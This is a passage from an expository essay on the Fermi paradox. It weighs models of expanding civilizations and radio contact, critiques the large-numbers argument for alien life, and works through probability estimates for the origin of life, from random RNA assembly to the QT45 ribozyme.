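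This weakens the evidence from the absence of visitors. In the one-in-ten case, the chance of seeing no recent settlers stays near 10 percent no matter how many civilizations tried to settle the Galaxy, because the final fraction of settled systems depends on how settlements form and die out. The absence of visitors is therefore much weaker evidence against a weak filter than e^(−Nx) suggests. The infrared surveys could also miss sparse settlement. If settlers can use only 3 percent of systems, they would typically collect about 3 percent of the starlight, which Curtis and colleagues would miss in most galaxies.

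The explanation works only if settlements usually last no more than a few times as long as it takes to found the next one. It also assumes that civilizations never learn to build in systems without a suitable planet. If they did, most of the Galaxy would fill up.

### Fast expansion and an empty sky

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which "grabby" civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, yet we see none. A grabby civilization is defined as one that expands at a steady speed in every direction, changes the look of the space it controls, and stops only when it meets another.

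The model has three parameters. The first describes how the chance of a new grabby civilization grows with time. It depends on the number of hard steps, which are trial-and-error steps expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps rises as the nth power of the time available, and the model uses 6 as a middle value for the power. The second parameter sets how often grabby civilizations arise, estimated by assuming that the present is a typical date for one to begin. The third is the speed of expansion, inferred from the empty sky.

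A fast expansion can explain the empty sky because it arrives soon after its own light. Ignoring the expansion of space, one that begins a billion light-years away and travels at 90 percent of the speed of light arrives about 110 million years after its light does. Anyone here could watch it approach only during that interval, because nothing is visible earlier and the newcomers control the place afterward. At half the speed of light, the interval is a billion years, so many more observers would see an expansion on its way. If expansions are fast, observers in places that nobody has taken over should therefore often see nothing.

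The explanation fails at lower speeds. With a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, more than three quarters of grabby civilizations could already see another when they began. The paper concludes that expansion must be faster than that, which would rule out Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rockets as the usual method.

The model makes the required filter weaker, though still very strong. It estimates roughly one grabby civilization per million galaxies. At the authors' galaxy density, the region that is now our observable universe would eventually contain about 800,000 of them, or one for every 5 × 10^15 habitable planets. The chance per planet is then about 2 × 10^-16, a million times higher than the 2 × 10^-22 in the table. Most of these civilizations have not begun yet, or are too far away for their light to have reached us. In that case, Npq could be much greater than 1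 without contradicting astronomical observations.

No direct evidence supports the existence of grabby civilizations. The paper that proposes them infers their existence from how early humanity seems to have appeared in the history of the universe, and it describes its model as plausibly oversimplified. Still, the model shows that our failure to see other civilizations is weaker evidence of their absence than a simple count of planets suggests.

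The same model limits how many quieter civilizations there could be. If more than about one in 10,000 of them became grabby, we would not expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way. Many quiet neighbors would therefore imply that a civilization like ours has a very low chance of expanding.

### Signals at short range

Radio searches cover far fewer planets than any row of the table. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculate the chance that we would have received a signal by now. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive signals. Disasters can return a planet to an earlier stage, and planets around red dwarfs lose all life more often. Contact occurs if a signal from within 500 light-years reaches Earth during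 the 65 years in which we have been able to detect one. The model does not include travel between stars.

They first chose values based partly on Earth's history, with habitable planets around 20 percent of stars and an average Space Age of 1,000 years. These values gave a 23 percent chance of contact within 500 light-years, but only 0.2 percent within 100. They then ran the model with 100,000 random combinations of values for each assumed share of stars with habitable planets. The table gives the median upper limit on the chance of contact.

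| Stars with a habitable planet | All combinations | Earth-like timing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.070 | 0.009 |
| 60 percent | 0.416 | 0.054 |

"Earth-like timing" means that planets take about 4.5 billion years on average to reach a Space Age, which then lasts at least 100 years. Spahn and Teufl conclude that if Earth is typical, the lack of contact is not a paradox. But the medians depend heavily on the ranges they chose, including an upper limit of 10,000 years for the average Space Age. The results also cluster near 0 and near 1, so contact is almost certain in many combinations even where the median is 0.416.

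The more robust result is that a short range and a short listening time make silence easy to explain. Their star density gives about 2.1 million stars within 500 light-years, or 420,000 habitable planets if one star in five has one. For an even chance of silence, the chance that we detect a signal from any given planet can be as high as about one in 600,000, compared with 10^-11 for the whole Milky Way. Timing alone could make it that small. If every one of these planets produced a civilization that sent signals for 1,000 years at some point in five billion years, the chance that a given civilization's signals would reach us during our 65 years of listening would be about one in five million, and we would expect only 0.09 detections.

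*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion even though it assumes that every Earth-like habitable planet eventually develops intelligent life. If civilizations last between about 5,000 and 100,000 years, several could exist in the Galaxy at once without detecting each other. Searches have also covered only a tiny part of the possible signals. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite a comparison with someone who searches a swimming pool's worth of seawater, finds no dolphins, and concludes that the ocean has none.

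Even when civilizations are common, they can be too far apart to detect one another. Prantzos estimates the typical spacing between civilizations by spreading them evenly through the disk of the Milky Way. If 60,000 existed at the same time, they would be about 800 light-years apart, too far for most to detect a neighbor if their detection range is 500 light-years. A filter that lets through one planet in a million is therefore compatible with radio silence, provided that the survivors stay at home and build nothing visible from farther away. Because the range is short, no strong filter is needed before civilizations start sending signals. The filter over the whole path to a visible civilization must still be just as strong, because we could see a large expansion from much farther away.

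## Whether many planets make other civilizations certain

The more planets there are, the stronger a filter must be to explain why we have detected no other civilizations. Many people also conclude from the large number of planets that other civilizations must exist. This is the large-numbers argument. It concerns p, the chance that a habitable planet produces a civilization like ours, or sometimes only the part of p that covers the origin of life. The argument does not require other civilizations to be visible to us, so the lack of detections does not refute it.

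### Versions of the argument

The statistician Amir Aczel makes this argument in his book *Probability 1: Why There Must Be Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1998), concluding that the probability of intelligent life elsewhere is practically 1. *We are definitely not alone*, a review in The Independent, reduces the book's case to the claim that among some 10^23 stars, more than one must have an inhabited planet.

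That conclusion depends on a number that Aczel had to assume. According to a Goodreads review of *Probability 1*, Aczel put the chance of life on a habitable-zone planet at one in a trillion, without evidence. By Frank and Sullivan's counts, this chance gives about four billion planets with life in the observable universe, so Aczel's certainty is justified if his assumption is correct. The expected number in the Milky Way, however, is only 0.06. The reviewer objects that the chance could just as easily be one in a trillion trillion trillion. The expected number for the observable universe would then be 4 × 10^-15, and the same method would show that we are almost certainly alone. Another reader notes that the final calculation covers only life, although Aczel promises in the book to address intelligent life.

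Shorter versions of the argument leave out the chance per planet. The astronaut Helen Sharman said that aliens exist and "there's no two ways about it" because there are so many billions of stars (The Irish News, *Aliens exist and could be here on Earth, first British astronaut says*, 2020). Tim Peake, another astronaut, thinks the universe is "teeming with life" and points to the hundreds of billions of stars in the Milky Way. The philosopher Christopher Cowie quotes both as examples of an argument that many scientists accept (*Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, 2025).

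In Scientific American's *Why We Probably Won't Find Aliens Anytime Soon*, the astronomer Christopher Walker calls life elsewhere "effectively guaranteed" and estimates that the Milky Way has three billion Earth-like planets. "For the sake of argument", Walker assumes a one in 100 chance each for life, intelligence and technology. The combined chance is one in a million, which gives 3,000 civilizations. If each chance were one in 10,000 instead, the expected number would be 0.003.

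*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) states the argument more cautiously. It adds moons, oceans and hydrothermal systems to the list of places where life could begin, and concludes only that there may be enough of them to make life likely somewhere. Counting moons increases N, but counting each hydrothermal vent separately makes no difference, because the chance of life on a planet already includes everything that could happen there.

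### Frank and Sullivan's line

Frank and Sullivan approach the problem from the other direction. Instead of assuming a chance per planet, they calculate how low it would have to be for humanity to be alone. Their "bio-technical probability" is the same quantity as p, and the calculation is short:

1. For the observable universe, N is 4 × 10^21.
2. The expected number of technological civilizations that have ever arisen is Np.
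3. Set this number at 0.01, so that if the history of the universe ran 100 times, only about one run would produce a technological civilization.
4. Then p = 0.01 ÷ (4 × 10^21) = 2.5 × 10^-24.

Frank and Sullivan call this value the "pessimism line". If p is lower, we are probably the only technological civilization that has ever existed in the observable universe. They also write that if p is higher, we can be assured that there have been others, but the table shows why this does not follow. It treats planets as independent, so the expected number of other civilizations is very nearly Np.

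| Chance per planet (p) | Expected number of others | Chance of at least one other |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-30 | 4 × 10^-9 | 4 in a billion |
| 2.5 × 10^-24 (the published line) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2.5 × 10^-22 (1/N) | 1 | 63% |
| 1.15 × 10^-21 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 10^-18 | 4,000 | practically certain |

If p were just above the published line, we would still almost certainly be alone. For us to be 99 percent sure that we are not, p would have to be about 460 times higher. Häggström (2016), in *The New York Times claim about extraterrestrials*, makes the same criticism, that Frank and Sullivan probably meant the factor of 0.01 to be conservative but it has the opposite effect. In later articles for the public, Frank uses 10^-22 instead, which is roughly 1/N.

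With the threshold moved to about 10^-21, the result is sound but conditional. If the chance that a planet produces a technological civilization is above that threshold, other such civilizations have almost certainly existed. The paper does not argue that the chance is that high.

### "Yes, There Have Been Aliens"

Frank went further in a June 2016 essay for The New York Times, headlined "Yes, There Have Been Aliens". The newspaper's editors chose the headline, which "injected a certainty Frank didn't intend", according to Centauri Dreams' *Toward An Archaeology of Exo-Civilizations* (2018). Häggström replies that the essay itself makes the same claim. In it, Frank writes that the pessimism needed to doubt that an advanced extraterrestrial civilization has ever existed "borders on the irrational".

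To justify that sentence, Frank would need strong evidence that p is at least 10^-22, and Häggström finds none in the essay or the paper. As far as anyone knows, p could be 0.9, 10^-10, 10^-30 or 10^-100. Häggström adds that if the silence means pq is tiny, as in the great filter argument, then at least one of p and q must be tiny. Anyone who rejects 10^-22 for p as absurdly pessimistic then has to accept a similar value for q.

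Ross Andersen in The Atlantic and Ethan Siegel in Forbes also criticized the essay. Andersen's article, "Fancy Math Can't Make Aliens Real", objected in particular to the word "irrational". Frank answered both critics a month later in an article for National Public Radio, *Were There Aliens Before Us?* (2016), and conceded this point. Frank writes that a small threshold does not prove that other civilizations have existed, and that the data support only a claim about where the threshold lies.

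Frank rejected the objection that combining all the biological unknowns into one probability hides how small each could be. If life, intelligence and technology each have a one in a million chance, the combined chance is 10^-18, which by Frank's count still leaves 10,000 civilizations. Many people who call civilizations rare have in mind a chance far above 10^-22, the level at which his count would leave only one. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter calculated a chance of 10^-20 and thought it was more than low enough to make humanity unique in the visible universe, but by Frank's count it leaves about 100 civilizations.

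Frank also continues to put the burden of proof on those who think we are alone. He argues that there have been about 10^22 habitable planets, so anyone who believes that only one produced a civilization should explain why the others didn't. This is a fair demand of someone who claims to know that we are alone. But someone who claims that others have existed is also making a claim about the chance per planet, and the number of planets is no evidence for that claim. Someone who says that nobody knows has no such burden. Frank accepts that without more data we must remain "formally agnostic", but thinks that recent biology favors the optimists.

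### The missing premise

The large-numbers argument also needs the premise that the chance of a civilization arising on any one planet is not far below 1/N, where N is the number of planets. 1/N is 2.5 × 10^-22 for the observable universe and 1.7 × 10^-11 for the Milky Way. Sharman's conclusion that aliens exist somewhere therefore requires a much weaker premise than Peake's conclusion that the universe is teeming with life.

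Searching for life requires an even stronger premise, that life is common enough in the Galaxy for us to have a reasonable hope of finding it. Cowie calls confidence in this premise "Optimism". If only one or two other planets in the Milky Way had life, looking for them among billions would make little sense.

In *Big Numbers and Induction in the Case for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1993), the philosopher Roy Mash found that believers in extraterrestrial intelligence nearly always fill the gap by appealing openly to big numbers, and often rely, without saying so, on a generalization from the single case of Earth. He considered whether big numbers could make such a generalization acceptable, and concluded that the dispute comes down to conflicting intuitions that present knowledge could not resolve. Three decades later, after the discovery of thousands of planets around other stars, Cowie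 asked whether we are in a better position to supply the premise.

### Earth as a typical planet

The principle of mediocrity, also called the Copernican principle, is the assumption that Earth is a fairly typical planet. On this reasoning, a fair share of other planets should have intelligent life, since Earth does.

Cowie explains the idea with marbles. If a bag holds six red marbles, two yellow and two blue, a random draw is more likely to be red than any other color. If you don't know what is in the bag and you draw a red marble, you have some reason to think that red is the most common color. In the same way, we have "drawn" Earth from the set of all planets and found it inhabited.

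If Earth were a planet picked at random, the intelligent life on it would be strong evidence that such life is common. If only one planet in a billion were inhabited, a random pick would have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding life. But Earth is the planet we live on, and we could only have found ourselves on a planet with intelligent life. Cowie compares this observation selection effect to drawing from a bag in which any marble turns red when you touch it, so you can't learn the color of the other marbles from the red one you drew.

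Cowie and Mash also object that the principle supports conclusions nobody accepts, such as that shoelaces, or Earth's exact number of gallons of water, are widespread in the Galaxy because Earth has them. A defender could limit the principle to more general features, such as having a crust or an ocean. It seems reasonable to expect those elsewhere, but that is because we understand how crusts and oceans form, and we lack that understanding for life.

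The same assumption can go unnoticed in a calculation. Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice estimated that the Milky Way has at least 36 civilizations able to communicate with us. According to Scientific American, they assumed that intelligent life appears on other habitable Earth-like planets about 4.5 to 5.5 billion years after the planets form, roughly as it did here. The astronomer David Kipping called this "a very specific and strong assumption" and saw no evidence that it was safe. The estimate therefore assumes the premise that the large-numbers argument needs, that planets like Earth produce intelligence.

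### Water and organic elements

Astronomers know far more about other planets than they did when Mash wrote. Billions of planets lie in habitable zones. Liquid water once existed on Mars and still exists inside some moons of the giant planets. Carbon, nitrogen and the other main elements of life are common in space, and even amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, occur beyond Earth. Cowie therefore grants the stronger premise that an enormous number of places have both water and the basic elements of life.

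Getting from there to Optimism requires assuming that wherever the ingredients of something exist, we have a reasonable chance of finding the thing itself. Cowie's counterexample is spaghetti bolognese. Like life, it consists of water and common elements, but nobody expects to find it across the Galaxy. The comparison is imperfect because bolognese needs a cook, while life must once have arisen without any living thing to make it. But it does establish that ingredients alone are not enough, which is all Cowie has to show.

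Finding one more ingredient can settle the matter when you know everything that is needed. If you have all the hearts, clubs and spades from a pack of cards, you know the pack is complete once you find the diamonds. Nobody has a full list of what life needs, so nobody can tell how much is still missing after water and the right elements.

The missing part could be large enough to outweigh any count of planets. Some authors have calculated that the chance of simple life assembling at random is as low as one in 10^1000. Cowie compares this to a lottery that draws one number between 1 and 10^1000. With a hundred billion tickets, about one for each star in the Milky Way, the chance of winning would be 10^-989. Including every star in the observable universe would multiply the number of tickets by less than 10^12, which would hardly change the exponent.

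Few scientists think that life assembled at random in a single step, so the odds of random assembly are not an estimate of the actual chance that life starts on a planet. The number of planets matters only relative to that chance. Optimists need a reason to believe that chemistry gives much better odds than random assembly.

### Counting inhabited planets

The most direct way to learn the odds would be to examine many planets with suitable conditions and count how many have life. Cowie calls this frequency sampling. We can't do it yet, since we know of no life beyond Earth. The signs of life that astronomers look for have also proved hard to interpret, as Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2026) discusses.

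Future surveys could help, but some results would be more informative than others. Walker mentions the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned NASA telescope that would study dozens of potentially Earth-like planets. If it examined 50 at random, could detect life reliably, and found none, astronomers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 6 percent of such planets have life. That result would do little to weaken the large-numbers argument, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of life on each planet would give 60 planets with life in the Milky Way.

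Finding life on one planet would be much more informative. If the chance of life on each planet were one in a thousand, a survey of 50 planets would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding any, so a discovery would make a chance below one in a thousand hard to believe. At one in a thousand, the observable universe would have 4 × 10^18 planets with life, and the chance of life leading to a civilization would need to be only about 10^-18 for another civilization to be 99 percent certain.

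The discovery would have to be of life with a separate origin, as Scientific American's *Life's Probability Problem* points out. Microbes on Mars that shared an ancestor with life on Earth would show that life can travel between planets, but would leave us with one known origin. Centauri Dreams' *The Rest is Silence* (2025) notes that what we have seen is consistent with both a universe with no other life and one full of undiscovered civilizations, and this will remain true until we find a second origin.

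The Independent's reviewer sees only two possibilities, that life is abundant in the universe or that Earth has the only life there is. That is roughly right, because for there to be just a few others, the chance per planet would have to be close to one divided by the number of planets. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) describes a similar view of the chance itself from Kipping and Lewis, who compare planets to many vessels of water in which someone tries to dissolve an unknown compound. Before the first test, we should expect the compound to dissolve nearly every time or hardly ever, since it would be odd for it to dissolve in about half the vessels. The comparison makes middling chances less plausible, but does not favor high ones over low ones.

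### A known pathway to life

Without a count, scientists could estimate the odds from a theory of how life begins. They would need to know a pathway from nonliving chemistry to life and how likely each step is on a given planet. Cowie points out that finding such a pathway is still the central task of research on life's origin. Several rival theories could also be enough if all of them made life reasonably likely, but in Cowie's reading the existing ones suggest it is unlikely, because they tend to need finely tuned temperature, acidity, salinity and minerals. In the "RNA world" theory, for example, life began with RNA, a relative of DNA that can store information and speed up reactions. RNA breaks down easily in water, so the theory has to explain how it lasted long enough for life to begin.

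Recent estimates still have to assume a probability that life emerges on a suitable planet. *From Little Red Dots to Living Worlds* (2026) considers planets that could have received organic molecules made in "little red dots", a kind of compact galaxy. It multiplies the number of temperate rocky planets by the fractions that survive their surroundings, stay habitable, receive the molecules and have surfaces where the right chemistry can happen. It then multiplies the result by the probability that lasting life emerges, for which it assumes a range of values.

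Lane reads the research much more favorably than Cowie and argues that many apparent obstacles to life's origin have recently fallen. The work that Lane cites includes studies of:

- how RNA could emerge from the mixed products of early chemical reactions
- how hydrogen could have helped make long-chain fatty acids, a possible membrane material, in ancient hydrothermal vents
- how pantetheine, a part of a molecule that all cells use, could form in water
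- how simple membrane-bound compartments could form from phospholipids, the main material of modern cell membranes
- how RNA molecules can drive the evolution of other RNA molecules

Lane also cites assembly theory, which measures a molecule's complexity by the number of steps needed to build it. According to this theory, molecules that need more than about 15 steps and occur in large numbers must come from some factory-like process, so life did not form by chance.

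These results are good evidence against the random lottery. They show that natural chemistry can produce several of the parts, and assembly theory gives a reason to think some kind of selection began early. But they don't show how often these reactions happen on a planet. To supply the missing premise, optimists would have to show how often planets provide the right conditions in the right order, and how often the whole sequence ends in something that reproduces and evolves. A single very unlikely step could make the total chance tiny, even if the other steps are easy.

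Lane concludes that we have no evidence for a nearly universal obstacle before humanity's present stage. But our failure to detect other civilizations is some evidence for one, unless later obstacles or concealment can explain it, and Lane favors concealment. Plausible accounts of the separate steps do not rule out an early obstacle, because Hanson already grants that each step can seem plausible.

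The case is stronger for some of the later steps. Lane cites a count of 45 independent origins of simple multicellular life on Earth, along with evidence that complex brains evolved more than once. These repeated origins avoid much of the difficulty of generalizing from one case. A step that many lineages have taken separately is probably not extremely hard for life that has already come that far. There is no similar evidence for the origin of life, because all known life descends from a single source. Later origins might have failed because existing life had already taken the available niches, so the lack of a second one is weak evidence that the step is hard.

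### From Earth to other planets

Some optimists appeal to life's early start on Earth, though *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) warns that this is not, in general, valid evidence that life begins easily. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, argues instead that our existence favors a rapid origin. Even if life was likely to begin on Earth, it might be unlikely elsewhere, because it could depend on some detail of Earth's chemistry or history that few other planets share. Without knowing how life begins, we can't tell which similarities matter. Cowie points out that two analyses favoring a high chance of life on Earth, one by Lineweaver and Davis and the other by Kipping, caution against applying their results to other planets.

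Another reply is that life is too remarkable to be a fluke. Ten heads in a row can happen by luck, but if you threw a pack of cards in the air and they spelled your name when they landed, it would be hard to believe that was luck. Optimists who compare life to the cards conclude that nature must contain a pathway that makes life reasonably likely.

Cowie answers that a fluke may still be the best explanation. If we knew that nobody had arranged the cards, a law of physics that favored your name would be at least as strange as luck. A pathway to life could also exist but rarely succeed. Suppose it gave each habitable planet a 10^-15 chance of life. The observable universe would then have about four million planets with life, so finding that life exists somewhere would be no surprise. But the expected number in the Milky Way would be 0.00006, and searches for life there would almost certainly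 fail.

The large number of planets helps the optimists because they only have to show that p is not extremely small, not that life or intelligence is common. If the path to a civilization had seven steps, each with a pass probability of at least one in a thousand, p would be at least 10^-21. The chance of another civilization somewhere in the observable universe would then be at least 98 percent. Repeated evolution on Earth makes such a minimum plausible for some of the later steps, but nobody has established one for the origin of life.

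## How improbable a single step can be

It is hard to set a minimum probability for the origin of life because, however many planets there are, a step can be so improbable that it is unlikely to happen on any of them. Suppose a step needs several independent parts to come together at the same time, and each part has a one in ten chance of being in place. A step with ten parts then succeeds on average once in 10^10 trials, and a step with thirty parts once in 10^30. Ten times as many planets would provide ten times as many trials, which makes up for only one more part.

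### One sequence of four letters

RNA, for example, is a chain built from four kinds of unit, written as the letters A, C, G and U. Suppose life can begin only with one exact sequence of L letters, and each trial strings L letters together at random. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible sequences by four, so a trial succeeds with probability 4^-L.

With one trial on each of 10^22 planets, the expected number of successes falls to one at about 37 letters. A planet with ponds or oceans would have far more trials, but even 10^30 trials per planet would raise the limit only to about 86 letters. A tenfold increase in planets adds 1.66 letters to the limit, because 4^1.66 is 10. The table shows how quickly the odds fall beyond these limits.

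| Letters in the sequence | Expected successes, one trial per planet | Expected successes, 10^30 trials per planet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^39 |
| 40 | 0.008 | 8 × 10^27 |
| 60 | 8 × 10^-15 | 8 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^-39 | 6 × 10^-9 |
| 200 | 4 × 10^-99 | 4 × 10^-69 |

The highest planet count given earlier, 5 × 10^23, would raise either limit by less than three letters. A single step like this could therefore keep the observable universe empty. A real step would be this improbable only if just one sequence worked and nothing guided the search.

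### When many sequences work

The first assumption is almost certainly false. Ribozymes are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions, and much of a ribozyme's chain only has to fold into the right shape. Two paired letters can often change together without harm, and the chain can hold extra letters at some points. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, estimates that ribozymes such as the hammerhead, a small one that cuts RNA, occur about once in 10^12 or 10^13 random sequences.

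For the origin of life, the most important ribozymes are those that copy RNA. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, describe one called QT45 that has only 45 letters. There are about 10^27 sequences of that length. By measuring which changes QT45 tolerates, the team estimates that about one random sequence in 10^16 would fold into a ribozyme of this type. That implies around 10^11 working versions, so finding any one of them by chance is about as hard as finding one exact sequence of 27 letters. With one trial on each of 10^22 planets, the expected number of successes would be 0.000008 if only one exact 45-letter sequence worked, but about a million at the team's estimated rate.

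Even this estimate may be too pessimistic. At that abundance, the team's starting pool of about 10^13 sequences would have had only a one in a thousand chance of containing such a ribozyme. Yet the pool yielded QT45's ancestor and two unrelated RNA copiers, which suggests that RNA copiers as a group are much more common than QT45 alone.

The probability still falls exponentially with the number of letters that have to be right, so a long enough set of requirements is unlikely to be met on any planet, however many planets there are. If half the letters in a chain are free to vary, the limits of 37 and 86 letters double to about 73 and 173, and a tenfold increase in planets adds 3.3 letters to each limit instead of 1.66.

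### Koonin's and Totani's calculations

Koonin (2007), in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, used a deliberately generous number of trials. The calculation assumes 10^21 habitable planets, each with a habitable layer ten kilometers thick. It also assumes that in 1 percent of that layer, every cubic centimeter produces one new RNA molecule per second for ten billion years. This gives 1.5 × 10^61 trials, enough to find one exact sequence of about 102 letters.

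Koonin then considered a much more demanding start. Modern cells use proteins to copy their genes, and they build them by translation, in which a machine made partly of RNA reads the genes. If copying and translation had to arise together, Koonin estimated, they would need at least 1,800 letters: 1,000 for the core of the machine, 300 for ten adaptors that bring in amino acids, and 500 for the gene of a copying protein. The chance of this happening anywhere in the observable universe is below 10^-1018.

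Koonin took this possibility seriously partly because the RNA copiers of 2007 could add only about ten letters to a chain. Koonin proposed that even such an event must happen somewhere in an infinite universe. Showing that evolution can begin with something simpler, and finding a route from there to translation, would refute this explanation, Koonin said. QT45 makes a simpler start more plausible, but it does not yet evolve on its own.

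Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, modeled how the chains form instead of assuming a supply of finished ones. In this model, letters join chains one at a time on clay surfaces, with about one addition per yearly cycle on average, so most chains stay very short. A ten-letter chain is about 360,000 times rarer than a single letter, and each further letter makes a chain rarer by a larger factor than the last. Totani assumes one habitable planet per ten stars, 10^25 available letters on each planet and 500 million cycles.

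On these assumptions, random growth would produce a particular sequence of 21 letters around a typical star, 27 letters somewhere in a galaxy, and 32 letters somewhere in the observable universe. A particular sequence of 40 letters would require 10^39 stars. Totani notes that RNA shorter than 25 letters shows no specific function and that biologists hope to find self-copying RNA only at lengths above about 40 to 60 letters. If two identical strands had to form, one to copy and one to serve as the template, the required length would in effect double.

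| Calculation | Longest exact sequence expected once in the observable universe |
|---|---|
| One trial per planet | 37 letters |
| 10^30 trials per planet | 86 letters |
| Koonin | 102 letters |
| Totani, growth within one cycle | 32 letters |
| Totani, growth over five cycles | 42 letters |

Koonin's limit is higher mainly because his calculation ignores how hard it is to make long chains. In the last row, a fifth of Totani's chains survive each cycle and keep growing in the next.

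That small change in the chemistry makes an enormous difference to QT45. With growth within one cycle, Totani's formula combined with QT45's length and estimated abundance gives one success per 2.5 × 10^39 stars, so there is practically no chance of one in the observable universe. With growth over five cycles, the same formula gives one success per 2 × 10^15 stars, or about five million in the observable universe. The change raises the expected number of successes by a factor of about 10^24, which is more than the number of planets in the observable universe.

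Totani's limits also support the view that life is either very common or extremely rare. A sequence that arises once in the observable universe is only 11 letters longer than one that arises around nearly every star, so the length that life needs probably falls outside that narrow range.

### The rate at which life begins

Sandberg and colleagues leave the mechanism open. They treat the origin of life as an event that happens at some average rate, and calculate the fraction of habitable planets that produce life as

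fraction with life = 1 − e^(−λVt)

- λ (lambda) is the average number of origins per unit of volume and time in suitable material.
- V is the volume of that material on a planet.
- t is the time for which the conditions last.

This is the lottery formula again, with λVt as the average number of origins of life per planet. If λVt is 0.001, about one planet in a thousand has life, and if it is 10, nearly every planet does.

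The time t could range over three orders of magnitude, from ten million years if life can begin only during a rare geological period to ten billion years if it can begin whenever a planet is habitable. The volume V is much less certain. Life might be able to start in deep water over much of a planet, or only in a thin film near a source of heat where the right molecules are highly concentrated. Each of these restrictions could reduce V by ten or more orders of magnitude, so Sandberg and colleagues allow for a range of at least 20.

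Most of the uncertainty is in λ. As an extreme upper limit, they use the rate at which bacteria divide, as if lifeless matter could produce cells as fast as living cells do. For the lower end, they use Levinthal's paradox, a puzzle about how proteins fold. A protein has to fold into a particular shape to work, and a moderate-sized one trying shapes at random would need more than 10^200 times the present age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favored chains whose internal forces guide them there. Before evolution began, a comparable search would have needed some other guidance, and any such mechanism is speculative.

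Sandberg and colleagues therefore allow 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty for λVt in a simulation of the Drake equation, a range they consider conservative. Because probability falls exponentially with size, a fairly ordinary uncertainty about size becomes a huge uncertainty about probability. In the RNA example, 200 orders of magnitude correspond to about 330 letters, so not knowing whether the first living system needed 30 exact letters or 360 is enough to produce that much uncertainty.

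The figure is a judgment about how much we don't know, and the protein example can support either side. It shows how long a blind search could take, but real proteins fold easily, so it also shows how wrong a calculation that assumes blind search can be. A low value of λ is therefore possible but not established.

### Building in stages

The main objection to the random-assembly calculations is that chemistry might preserve partial successes, in which case the waiting times for each stage add up instead of multiplying. Suppose an exact sequence of 100 letters forms in ten blocks of ten letters, and each correct block stays in place during the search for the next. A block has about a million possible sequences, so finding all ten takes roughly ten million trials. Finding all 100 letters at once would take about 10^60 trials.

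*The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) models the formation of a primitive cell that takes about a billion bits to describe. The chance of guessing that many bits at random is around 10^-300,000,000. In the model, such a cell could form within 500 million years if chemistry permanently kept the results of about one interaction in 100 million. The model does not show that early chemistry could do this.

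Higgs describes one way to preserve progress. Because the letters of RNA pair up, loose letters can line up along a strand and form its complement without help from a ribozyme or protein. Copying that complement reproduces the original. A strand does not have to do anything useful to be copied this way, and strands that copy more easily or last longer will become more common. A useful sequence could then arise in a population that already reproduces, so its copies would not each have to form from scratch.

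Higgs developed this reply against Stephen Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design. Meyer calculated the probability of a functional protein of 150 amino acids as one in 10^164 and concluded that it could not have formed by chance. Higgs objects that life probably began with short RNA, and that laboratory searches regularly find working ribozymes in random RNA pools that fit in a test tube. This is a good answer to the claim that functional molecules are too rare to arise naturally. Higgs also calls the size of the universe irrelevant because life on Earth could arise only from material on Earth. But the inhabitants of a single lucky planet could say the same, so this argument does not show how common life is.

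Copying without ribozymes favors C and G over A and U, and Higgs says it is unclear whether this kind of selection makes useful sequences more or less likely. Partial copies can also pair with the wrong templates and scramble the sequence. In simulations by Higgs's group, mixtures of overlapping fragments could maintain patterns of 12 to 20 letters, but could barely maintain a 44-letter pattern containing a hammerhead ribozyme, even with the most optimistic settings. Nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of copying over many generations in the laboratory.

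Once a ribozyme can copy RNA, natural selection can improve it, but only if the benefits go to its own kind. In a well-mixed solution, the ribozyme also copies useless strands, which eventually take over. In Higgs's simulations, keeping relatives close together on a surface or inside membranes prevents this. In one surface model, the copiers survived until the chance of a harmful error reached about 14 percent per copy. When the strands mixed freely, the copiers survived only if copying was perfect.

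### Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026

QT45, an RNA molecule 45 letters long, is the best evidence so far that the gap between random chemistry and self-copying RNA may be small. Gianni and colleagues started with chains that contained random stretches of 20, 30 or 40 letters. Over 18 rounds, they selected molecules that could join short pieces of RNA in the order set by a template, and introduced mutations partway through. They then trimmed the best molecule from 51 letters to 45. Earlier RNA copiers had roughly 150 to 300 letters, and none could make its own sequence or the complementary one.

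QT45 can make both its complement and a copy of itself. It works in slightly alkaline ice at −7 °C, which concentrates the ingredients, and it adds three letters at a time. It made its complement from a mixture of all 64 possible three-letter pieces. To copy itself, it needed a chosen set of pieces, including one with six letters. These were separate reactions, each with a yield of about 0.2 percent after 72 days.

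A self-copying ribozyme has to fold up to work but unfold to serve as a template, and its complement tends to bind to it and disable both strands. The short pieces help by attaching to the template and holding it open. The team needed the six-letter piece because it binds more strongly than a triplet.

Accuracy is another obstacle. QT45 copied about 94 percent of letters correctly when making its complement, but only 11 percent of finished strands had no errors. The team's population model suggests that active versions would make up less than 0.5 percent of the population at this accuracy. At 97.4 percent, which another RNA copier has achieved, they would make up about 12 percent. Gianni and colleagues expect that both speed and accuracy will have to improve before QT45 can sustain itself, though it has evolved only briefly in the laboratory.

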